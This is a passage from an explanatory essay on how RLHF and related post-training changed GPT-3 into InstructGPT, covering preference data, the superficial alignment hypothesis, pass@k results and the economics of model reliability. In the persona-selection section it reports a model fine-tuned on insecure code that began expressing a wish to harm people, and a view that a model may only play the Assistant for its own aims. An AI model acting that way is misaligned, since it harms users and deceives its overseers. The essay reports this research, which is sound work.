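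The starting probabilities still matter. At β = 1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million needs a reward almost 14 points above the alternatives to become as likely as all of them together. In practice, PPO can also only reinforce answers that the model writes during training. With about eight answers per prompt, the model would almost never write such an unlikely answer, although it could learn something similar from its answers to other prompts.

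### What comparisons supply that a prompt cannot

A contractor who ranks outputs can see how the model went wrong, while someone who writes a prompt has to anticipate it. Lambert gives the example of two answers to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. One describes how the Apollo program culminated in a lunar landing and the collection of samples. The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home. Both are accurate, but a contractor can see at once that the second suits a six-year-old better, without writing a general rule about vocabulary.

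A demonstration gives the model one good answer and trains it to predict each token of that answer. Lambert's online textbook, RLHF Book, points out that RLHF instead uses feedback on the whole response, including negative feedback that shows the model what to avoid. For example, if an SFT model tends to add an unwanted second question after its answer, contractors can rank those outputs last, and training then makes them less likely.

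RLHF also uses far more feedback than a prompt can hold. The 33,000 prompts that contractors used for their rankings averaged 199 tokens, so the prompts alone would have filled GPT-3's 2,048-token window more than 3,000 times. The reward model then scored 256,000 new answers without further human work. Training stores the resulting changes in the language model's parameters, so they take up no space in the context window and apply even when the customer knows nothing about prompt engineering.

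Only some of these advantages are specific to RLHF. SFT also stores what the model learns in its parameters and can use thousands of requests. A developer can also use a reward model just to choose a prompt, as OpenAI did for the prompt it tested against InstructGPT. The comparisons added a judgement of the model's own outputs.

### What contractors preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on about 3,200 prompts from customers whose data they had not used for training. Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full-size GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They did so even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to make it follow instructions.

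Contractors compared models with 175 billion parameters each. They preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4 points).

The Bradley-Terry model, which converts preference rates into score gaps, gives a rough idea of how much the prompt helped. The 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 without the prompt corresponds to a gap of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, and the 71% preference over GPT-3 with the prompt corresponds to a gap of about 0.90. On this scale, this prompt closed nearly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but training still gave InstructGPT a large advantage.

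A person can prefer one answer to another when neither is usable, so the contractors also checked for particular faults. In tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, such as summarising a document, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. These tasks were about 12% of the test prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues combined the results for all model sizes. OpenAI's announcement gives 17% for InstructGPT, and a still lower rate for the model trained only on demonstrations. The results are therefore good evidence that further training reduced the problem, but not that reinforcement learning was responsible.

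InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, and was more likely to attempt the right task. According to the announcement, 90% of its answers were appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 81% for GPT-3. But about one in five of its summaries would have contained invented details, so a company that needed summaries without them would have had to check the output before sending it to customers.

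One example that Ouyang and colleagues published shows both the improvement and what remained wrong. They selected the prompts to show a range of tasks, but did not select the outputs. In this example, the user asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed courgettes. GPT-3 continued the recipe with an instruction to bake them for 20 to 25 minutes. InstructGPT wrote the same instruction and then a list of ingredients, but the list included quantities that the recipe did not give, such as a pound of beef.

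The other prompt is a news report about the death of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed by three numbered questions. GPT-3 answered all three without any special prompt, because a page like this naturally continues with numbered answers, but it wrongly said that Chief Justice John Roberts had announced the death. InstructGPT correctly named the Supreme Court. Both models attempted the task, but they differed in accuracy.

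### How good was GPT-3's prompt?

The 71% figure depends on the prompt OpenAI gave GPT-3. Two of the paper's authors competed to write it. Each spent an hour working with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prompts. They chose the prompt that earned the highest average score from the reward model on a separate set of customers' requests.

This method of selection favoured GPT-3, because OpenAI could choose a prompt using thousands of requests and a model trained to predict the judges' preferences, while customers usually had only a few labelled examples. But the contest produced only four candidates, from two hours of work in total. OpenAI also put the same text before every request, although Reynolds and McDonell had found that prompts written for a single task often worked much better than general ones. The result therefore doesn't show how well GPT-3 would have done with the best possible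 prompt for each task.

The main test had another problem. Most of its requests came from people who had been using an early InstructGPT, so the requests tended to be plain instructions, which suited InstructGPT better. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These included lists to complete ("Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3."), sets of worked examples, and a text followed by the words "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:". The researchers left out the contest prompt because the customers had already designed these prompts for GPT-3.

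The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This is the paper's fairest test of prompting, because the customers had tried to write a suitable opening for each task. InstructGPT did better even on documents meant for a base model to continue. Its training had included some similar prompts, since about 15% of the requests that contractors used for their rankings were texts to continue.

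Not all the customers were experts, though. OpenAI's illustrations of their prompts include "Who was the best human who ever lived?" and "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times. The test also left out the prompts that companies had refined for their finished products. It is therefore strong evidence that RLHF and SFT together did better than ordinary customers' prompting, but weaker evidence about how they compare with a prompt that a company had spent weeks on.

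### How much more truthful was InstructGPT?

The paper describes the results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, differently in its introduction and its results section. According to the introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The results section, which relies on human judgments of the answers, describes the improvement as "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

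Automatic scoring may explain some of the difference. With a question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 model had an automatic score of 25.1% and the largest InstructGPT model had 68.9%. In the acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic measures had overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. In the NeurIPS conference version, Ouyang and colleagues changed "about twice as often" to "more often" and kept "small but significant". Their human evaluation supports a modest gain in truthfulness for all but the smallest model.

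### What the training cost

OpenAI measured its computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

| Training, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' requests, training on human feedback improved responses more than making the model 100 times larger. This holds when responses are judged by contractors' preferences, but it does not mean the 1.3-billion-parameter model knew as much as GPT-3. The smaller model would still lack any fact it had not learned in pretraining.

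The figures cover computing but not the work of the 40 contractors or the research needed to make the method work. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all the training runs, including experiments, cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. Few of OpenAI's customers could have done the same, because they would have needed GPT-3's parameters as well as the contractors. OpenAI could pay once and spread the cost over all its customers.

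### Whose preferences these were

The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each pair of outputs has a better one, and each contractor independently picks it with probability q, two contractors agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is about 84%. In reality, some pairs are harder to judge than others, and some have no better output because people want different things.

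The reward model could not easily be more consistent than the people it learned from. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the new group. The small difference suggests that the models had learned mostly shared preferences rather than individual habits.

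A separate set of contractors, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the main group did. But they came from the same two companies, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a wider public would judge the answers. Of the 19 people in the main group who responded to a survey, about half came from Southeast Asia and three-quarters were under 35.

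The judges were contractors rather than the customers who wrote the requests, so they had to guess from the text what a customer wanted and what the answer was for. A contractor might prefer a long, careful answer that was useless to a customer who needed one line for a web page. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, so OpenAI could not always tell which requests divided opinion.

The researchers also influenced the judgements by writing the contractors' instructions and answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT's results are somewhat more convincing because the evaluation used different priorities from those the reward model had learned.

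### How the recipe has changed

Developers have since replaced or added to most parts of this recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model by using the formula for the ideal policy to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. The reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the starting model, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The language model can then learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes DPO as much cheaper than RLHF with PPO, with about 80% or more of the final performance, and says it dominated openly available models in 2024. AI models now supply much of the feedback that people used to give. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning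 with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or tests the code, so they don't need a model of human preferences. This kind of training can use far more computing. RLHF Book estimates that about 5% of the total computing for DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that made the method popular, came after pretraining, and reports that the share has been growing. Lambert's March 2026 summary adds training on tasks that take many steps and use software tools. He says developers still use human preferences, but that work now changes more slowly and gets less attention.

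## Whether training added abilities or made existing ones dependable

OpenAI suggested that training had unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had, based on how small that training was. This is weak evidence on its own, because a little training can still teach a model something new. Later researchers studied more directly how few examples are enough and what changes in the model's output.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

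In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of the elicitation view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training.

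Researchers built LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. The training used no human comparisons and no reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts.

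| LIMA compared with | Share of prompts on which workers preferred LIMA or saw no clear difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003, trained with RLHF | 65% |

In the last row, LIMA did better than DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, but the two had different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The test may also have favored LIMA. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they admit that the writers of those prompts had significant contact with the writers of the training prompts.

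Zhou and colleagues also checked 50 of LIMA's answers against what the prompt asked for. They rated 25 excellent and 19 adequate, and 6 failed. That is a failure rate of 12%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 24%. The researchers concede that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, and that an unlucky random draw during text generation or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer.

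Their most persuasive result concerns conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 replies in ten test conversations. After they added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it must already have had most of what it needed. The result is also evidence that elicitation is not trivial, because without those 30 dialogues a user would have got a bad reply more than a third of the time.

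### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

LIMA shows that a little training can greatly change a model's answers. Lin and colleagues looked for where in an answer the change happens, in the paper that introduced the URIAL prompt.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared a base model's predictions with answers from a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7B-chat, that always took its most likely token. At each position in an answer, the base model received the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and ranked the possible next tokens. Over 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

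The tokens at the remaining positions mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's choices matched the tuned model's for "Chihuahua" and for most of the words about the dog's weight and length. The models' choices differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Two other pairs of models, whose developers had used SFT alone, showed a similar pattern.

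Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The result is good evidence that the base model had the facts, but much weaker evidence that it would have given them to a user, because at every position it was continuing text that the tuned model had written. By the fiftieth token, it had 49 tokens of a good answer to continue, and the earlier tokens had already established that the text was an answer rather than a list of further questions.

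Suppose a base model starts a usable answer with probability 0.2 and otherwise writes another question, but after a good first token it agrees with the tuned model completely. In a 100-token answer, the two models differ only at the first token, so they agree on 99% of tokens. But the base model gives a usable answer only 20% of the time, while the tuned model nearly always does. GPT-3's response to the request about the Moon landing went wrong in this way, at the beginning.

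A single token later in an answer can also matter. Writing "safe" instead of "unsafe", or changing one digit in a price, may be all that separates a good answer from a harmful one. Much of the agreement also comes from English itself, since any competent model will put "of" after "in spite". A count that weights every token equally is therefore a poor measure of how often an answer is usable.

### Skills that kept improving with more examples

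The tests that supported the hypothesis mostly measured which of two chatbot answers people or models preferred. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on sets of up to 10,000 examples, covering school mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

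Scores kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If b were 5, for instance, doubling the number of examples would multiply the score by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The law must eventually fail, because no score can exceed 100%, but Raghavendra and colleagues did not see the early plateau that the hypothesis suggests.

They then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more. The hypothesis therefore seems right about style but incomplete about skill.

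In one comparison, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. On GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. But when they asked GPT-4o to judge which answers were better, using the wording of LIMA's own evaluation, it chose the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model on the questions with several reasoning steps, so preferences are not always misleading. Still, a judge can prefer a friendly, well-organised answer that ends with the wrong number, and much of the evidence for LIMA and URIAL consists of such preferences.

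A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned a new skill, because training may have made it more consistent in using a method it already had. One result in the same paper suggests this. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples that didn't mention those events, it answered 32% correctly. The fine-tuning cannot have supplied the facts, so the model must have become better at guessing or at using knowledge it already had.

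*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the newsletter Interconnects, takes a position between the two sides. Lambert, who writes the newsletter, calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because later training changes how a model reasons as well as its style. But he thinks most of this training extracts and amplifies behaviour already present in the base model. He admits it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and considers it safer to assume the model met it in pretraining.

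### Measuring how much a base model has to be told

Part of the disagreement came from the word "superficial", which nobody had defined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model with parameters θ, as

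$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here P is a computer program that can use the model, and its length in bits includes any prompt, training examples or parameter changes it contains. Prompting, fine-tuning on a few examples and adjusting a few parameters are all ways of writing such a program, so they can all be compared by program length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but each working program the researchers find gives an upper limit on it.

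With nothing added, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program that compressed to 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, by more than 40 points, to 72.2%. Gaining another six points, to 78.4%, took a program about 275 times as large (about 151 kilobytes), and even the longest programs did little better. These results support the views of both Raghavendra and colleagues, that scores keep rising with more data, and Zhou and colleagues, that most of the gain can come from very little.

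Getting the best scores from a base model could take a lot of information. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 5 million bits to get its best result on GSM8K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt that filled GPT-3's 2,048-token window could hold at most about 32,000 bits. Unless a much shorter program exists, no prompt of that size could have got the best out of such a model. After the developers' post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training had put the necessary information into the parameters, so users did not have to supply it.

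Post-training also raised the best GSM8K result with a third model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%, a larger gain than better access to the same performance would produce. But the post-training data for both models included training examples for this test, which could partly explain both effects. The researchers ran two further tasks to separate the effects.

A short program can be hard to find. The measure counts the finished program but not the labelled data and computing used to find it. A customer in 2021 had to pay for that data and computing, so half a kilobyte of missing information could still have been a serious obstacle.

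### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning compared

LIMA and the experiments of Raghavendra and colleagues used only demonstrations, so even if the superficial alignment hypothesis were entirely correct, that would not show that reinforcement learning was useless. The most direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning helped comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who compared InstructGPT with the SFT model from which its reinforcement learning started. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time (±2 points).

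The two models had the same pretraining and the same demonstrations, but InstructGPT was also trained with reinforcement learning based on contractors' rankings. It therefore used more human work, and the comparison doesn't show how the other model would have performed if the contractors had spent those extra hours writing demonstrations.

The result is also hard to compare with the results for prompting. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4), which suggests that the prompted model was about as good as the SFT model. But when Ouyang and colleagues measured every model against the SFT model, SFT came out ahead of prompting. Preference rates do not form a perfect scale, and these margins overlap. SFT also meant that customers didn't have to supply a few-shot prompt, an advantage the rates don't measure.

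Demonstrations also vary in relevance. FLAN and T0 are two collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, each with an instruction attached. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the full-size GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (±4 points for both). On a seven-point quality scale, the FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 demonstrations.

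Ouyang and colleagues attribute the weaker results from public datasets to a mismatch with what customers wanted. Those datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, while customers mostly asked for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Training on 13,000 examples of the kind of work customers wanted helped more than training on a million examples from public datasets, which fits LIMA's finding that the quality and variety of examples mattered more than their quantity.

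### What choosing teaches that copying does not

SFT changes the training text but keeps the pretraining objective, so the model still learns to reproduce good and bad writing in the proportions found in its data. If contractors write clear answers 60% of the time and muddled ones 40% of the time, a model that imitates them perfectly will do the same. But if the same contractors compare the two kinds of answer, most will choose the clear one. If their preference gives clear answers a reward one point higher, and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a clear answer by e², from 1.5 to about 11. The model is then clear 92% of the time.

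Training on comparisons works because people can often recognise a better answer than they would write themselves. This also explains how a model trained this way could produce summaries that judges preferred to the reference summaries.

SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in the text the model practises on. In SFT, the model learns to predict each token from text a person wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a bad opening sentence, because competent writers delete it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole answer, so bad openings occur, and an answer that recovers can score higher than one that gets worse.

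A third argument concerns facts the model lacks. If a contractor's demonstration includes a fact the model never learned, imitation trains the model to state something it has no basis for, and it may learn to do the same elsewhere. Comparisons could correct this if contractors ranked admissions of ignorance above invented facts. OpenAI's results for InstructGPT do not support the argument, because the SFT model invented details less often than the model further trained on comparisons. Perhaps the contractors often failed to notice inventions, or preferred the fuller answers that contained them.

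Developers can also use human preferences to select demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues kept only top-voted Stack Exchange answers with at least ten points, then filtered them for length and style. LIMA therefore learned by imitating answers that people had already selected, and its training lacked only judgements of its own outputs.

### Succeeding once in many attempts

Since about 2024, researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers instead of a person. The results are not direct evidence of what RLHF did to GPT-3, but they show clearly how a model can become more reliable without gaining new abilities.

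The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and there are N problems,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right]$$

In an invented set of 100 problems, a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of 95 and no chance of solving the other five. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 70 problems and no chance of solving the remaining 30.

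| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 63% |
| 4 | 56% | 70% |
| 8 | 79% | 70% |
| 100 | 95% | 70% |

Training has more than tripled the model's usefulness on the first row, but on the last it has removed a quarter of what the model could do. Which result matters depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with automatic tests can run 100 attempts and keep the one that passes, at 100 times the cost. A company that answers customers' letters has no such test, so someone would have to read all 100 drafts.

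Real models show this crossing. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) cite several studies, including one by Yue and colleagues (2025), in which base models overtook their trained versions when both had very many attempts, such as 512. In their own experiments, they counted how many training problems a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning, then compared this with how many the starting model solved when they drew the same number of answers from it without further training. The model undergoing reinforcement learning solved problems faster at first but had solved fewer by the end. Only one of their two starting models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, was a base model. Meta had already tuned the other, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

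They traced the loss to an unintended effect. As the model settled on its answers to problems it could solve, it also tried fewer different answers to those it had never solved, even though those problems gave no reward and so should not have changed how it approached them.

People who hold the elicitation view take these results to show that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) also supports this view. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list it among the works in which a base model did well with its parameters unchanged and only the sampling method altered. Even simple voting can improve a base model's results without training. If the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 15% of the time, the most common answer in a large sample will almost always be correct,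 even though most single attempts are wrong.

Pass@k may overstate what the starting models can do. Song and colleagues found that these models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even with a large number of attempts. With so few candidates and hundreds of tries, a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and pass@k counts that as a success. The loss also seems avoidable. When Song and colleagues gave the model a bonus for answers it had rarely tried, it solved more of the training problems. Refined versions of the bonus also improved results on new problems, with one attempt and with many.

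Lambert reports that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems of this kind can far surpass what an earlier project achieved with up to 14.3 million worked examples, although differences between the base models may account for some of that. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a model with one billion parameters, a minimal amount of SFT taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. All these experiments used fairly small models, and they do not show whether much longer training on much larger ones would also mainly reinforce existing abilities.

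### Selecting one character from many

A base model can imitate a careless student or an expert, so post-training can also be described as choosing which character the model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe it this way in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They credit the idea to earlier work, including the simulator theory of 2022 and *the void*, a 2025 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist.

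The account treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character, so a model that learns to give answer y to request x becomes more like someone who would say y. This explains why a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious, but writing insecure code on request is only following instructions. If training had merely added a skill at writing insecure code, the wording of the request should have mattered much less.

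Marks and colleagues also cite research using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, such as one for sarcasm. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on that model after post-training, which suggests that post-training largely reuses what pretraining built.

The account predicts that a tuned assistant should recover from isolated mistakes but stop acting like a careful assistant under consistent evidence of a different character, as the model trained on insecure code did. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a prompt gives a base model odds of 20 to 1 that the next reply comes from a careful assistant, and the model then writes a reply that is ten times as likely to come from a careless one. The odds fall to 2 to 1, and later replies could easily be careless. If post-training has raised the starting odds to 10,000 to 1,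 the same slip leaves them at 1,000 to 1, and the next reply will almost certainly be careful. Four such slips in a row would bring those odds down to 1 to 1.

On a rival view, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes, so the character's good behaviour is a poor guide to what the model will do. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the view that the model is a neutral simulator with no aims beyond running the character. They are unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether anything besides the character has agency of its own.

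The account is also hard to test, because pretraining text contains so many characters that almost any behaviour will resemble one of them. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour utterly unlike any person or fictional character would count against the account, but also that it is often difficult to tell whether a given behaviour supports it. The account explains character better than skill, since casting the model as a brilliant mathematician doesn't help if the network cannot do the mathematics. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards whatever gets the right result, whether or not any character in the pretraining text would have worked that way, so the account may fit models less well as developers do more of this training.

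## What reliability was worth, and how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explains

Customers pay for usable output, whether training gave the model a new ability or only made an existing one more reliable. How much they gain from a more reliable model depends on what happens to the wrong answers.

### When an unreliable model pays

Suppose a company uses a model to answer letters from customers. Each correct answer saves the company S, each wrong answer that reaches a customer costs it E, and the model answers correctly with probability p. The company can send every answer unread, or it can pay an employee c to read each one and discard those that are wrong. If the employee misses a share m of the wrong answers, the average gains per letter are

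$$V_{\text{unread}} = pS - (1-p)E, \qquad V_{\text{checked}} = pS - c - m(1-p)E$$

If S is $5, E is $50 and c is $2 (invented figures), the company breaks even on unread answers at p = 50/55, or about 91%. If an employee checks the answers and never misses a mistake, it breaks even at 40%. If the employee misses one mistake in ten, it breaks even at 70%.

| Correct answers | Gain per letter, unread | Gain, perfect checker | Gain, checker who misses 1 mistake in 10 |
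|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −$28.00 | $0.00 | −$3.00 |
| 60% | −$17.00 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| 80% | −$6.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 95% | $2.25 | $2.75 | $2.50 |
| 99% | $4.45 | $2.95 | $2.90 |

Checking is the better choice until the model is right about 96% of the time. Above that, the employee's wages cost more than the mistakes would. As a model improves, it becomes worth using with a checker long before the company would save money by removing the checker.

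InstructGPT still made enough errors that checking its answers was worth the money. GPT-3 made things up in 41% of summaries and similar tasks, and InstructGPT in 21%. If these were the only errors, a checked answer would bring in an average of $0.95 from GPT-3 and $1.95 from InstructGPT at these prices. An unchecked answer would lose an average of $17.55 from GPT-3 and $6.55 from InstructGPT. The further training would have roughly doubled the model's value to a company that checked its answers, but a company that didn't check them would still have lost money.

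A copywriter who needs one good slogan can use a much worse model. Suppose a good slogan saves her $5 and reading one costs 10 cents of her time. If 15% of the model's slogans are good, she reads six or seven on average to find one, which costs about 67 cents. She would break even if only 2% were good, provided the drafts differ from one another and she can recognise a good one.

Occasional failures matter far more in work with several steps. If a task has five steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and one failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds only 59% of the time. For the whole task to succeed 91% of the time, each step has to succeed about 98% of the time. These figures apply if failures are independent and nobody corrects mistakes between steps.

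Finding a good prompt also costs money. If an employee spends 40 hours on it at $50 an hour, a gain of $1 per checked letter recovers the cost only after 2,000 letters. But a business could write a good prompt once and sell a product built around it to people who knew nothing about prompts, so base models could have commercial value even if hardly anyone could use them directly.

### Products built on GPT-3

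OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that in March 2021, nine months after the API opened, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and the API was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

These figures measure activity better than value. If a tool writes ten drafts and the user keeps one, all ten add to the word count, so an unreliable model may produce more words for the same amount of useful work. OpenAI did not say how many of the applications made money, or how many only prompted GPT-3 rather than using a version their developers had fine-tuned. An early InstructGPT had been in beta for about two months, so some developers may have been using that, although most of the 300 applications probably began with GPT-3.

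OpenAI described three customers in detail:

- Fable Studio used GPT-3 to write conversation for Lucy, a character in a virtual-reality story. Dialogue in a story has no single correct answer, and a base model has read a great deal of it.
- Algolia, a search company, used GPT-3 to find the passage in a publisher's archive that answered a reader's question. It reported precision of at least 91% in tests on 2.1 million news articles.
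- Viable used GPT-3 to summarise what a company's customers were complaining about, drawing on reviews, support tickets and chat logs.

Precision is the share of returned results that are right, so Algolia's figure does not show how often the system found nothing. The figure happens to match the break-even point for unread letters, but a wrong news article wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, which is much less serious than a $50 mistake. Algolia also said that GPT-3 answered complex questions correctly four times as often as BERT, an earlier language model from Google.

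Of the three examples, Viable is the hardest to reconcile with the view that base models sold only where errors did little harm or a person picked the output. A manager can't check the summary's accuracy without reading the reviews, which she bought the product to avoid. OpenAI gave no error rate for Viable, so we know that someone would buy such summaries but not whether they were dependable. All three examples come from an announcement in which OpenAI was promoting its API.

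Better-known products fit the view more easily. AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a model continues the story. GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Copilot ran on a version of Codex, which had learned by next-token prediction, and the programmer's half-written file served as the prompt. Jasper and Copy.ai sold drafts of marketing text that a customer could edit or generate again. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* reports that people had used large language models to make marketing materials, video game levels, recipes, poetry and film scripts.

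Some AI Dungeon players also came up with the assistant prompt on their own. Players could write their own scenarios from December 2019, when the game ran on GPT-2. One player later recalled that a popular kind of scenario set up a conversation between a human and a friendly, very helpful, advanced AI. He wrote his own in the summer of 2020, more than a year before Anthropic published its tests of a similar prompt.

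### How developers made up for the model

Some of the reliability in these products came from software around the model. By March 2021, OpenAI offered a classification service that searched a customer's labelled data for the examples most similar to each new case and put them in the prompt. OpenAI claimed that this often matched the best fine-tuned models, but published no scores with the claim. A second service searched a company's documents for relevant passages and added them to GPT-3's prompt, so the company could build a customer-support bot without fine-tuning.

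Both services reduced how much work users had to do to write a prompt, and neither needed RLHF. They count against the strong claim that prompting could not produce anything a business would use. But the classification service needed labelled data, and the support bot still had to avoid making up things that were not in the documents.

OpenAI also reviewed every application before it went into production and required developers to add safeguards, such as limits on use, tests, or human approval of outputs. Many of these rules were meant to prevent misuse, so they don't measure how often GPT-3 made ordinary mistakes. But they meant that some customers could not have run GPT-3 unattended even if doing so would have been economically worthwhile.

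Skill with prompts was still an advantage. Abran Maldonado, co-founder of Create Labs, worked with many first-time developers. He told OpenAI that those who built the most successful GPT-3 products were "great communicators" who could work out the nuances of prompt design. OpenAI presented this as good news for people without technical training, but it also implies that developers who were worse at prompting got less from the same model.

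### What people asked for

The best public evidence of how people used the API is the set of prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected to train InstructGPT's reward model. Contractors sorted the prompts into ten categories, which the table groups by what a user can do about a bad output.

| What the user can do | Categories | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more drafts and keep the best | Generation (45.6%), brainstorming (11.2%) | 56.8% |
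| Usually see the fault and ask again | Chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%) | 15.0% |
| Miss the fault without checking | Open questions (12.4%), summarising (4.2%), classification (3.5%), questions about a supplied text (2.6%), extraction (1.9%) | 24.6% |
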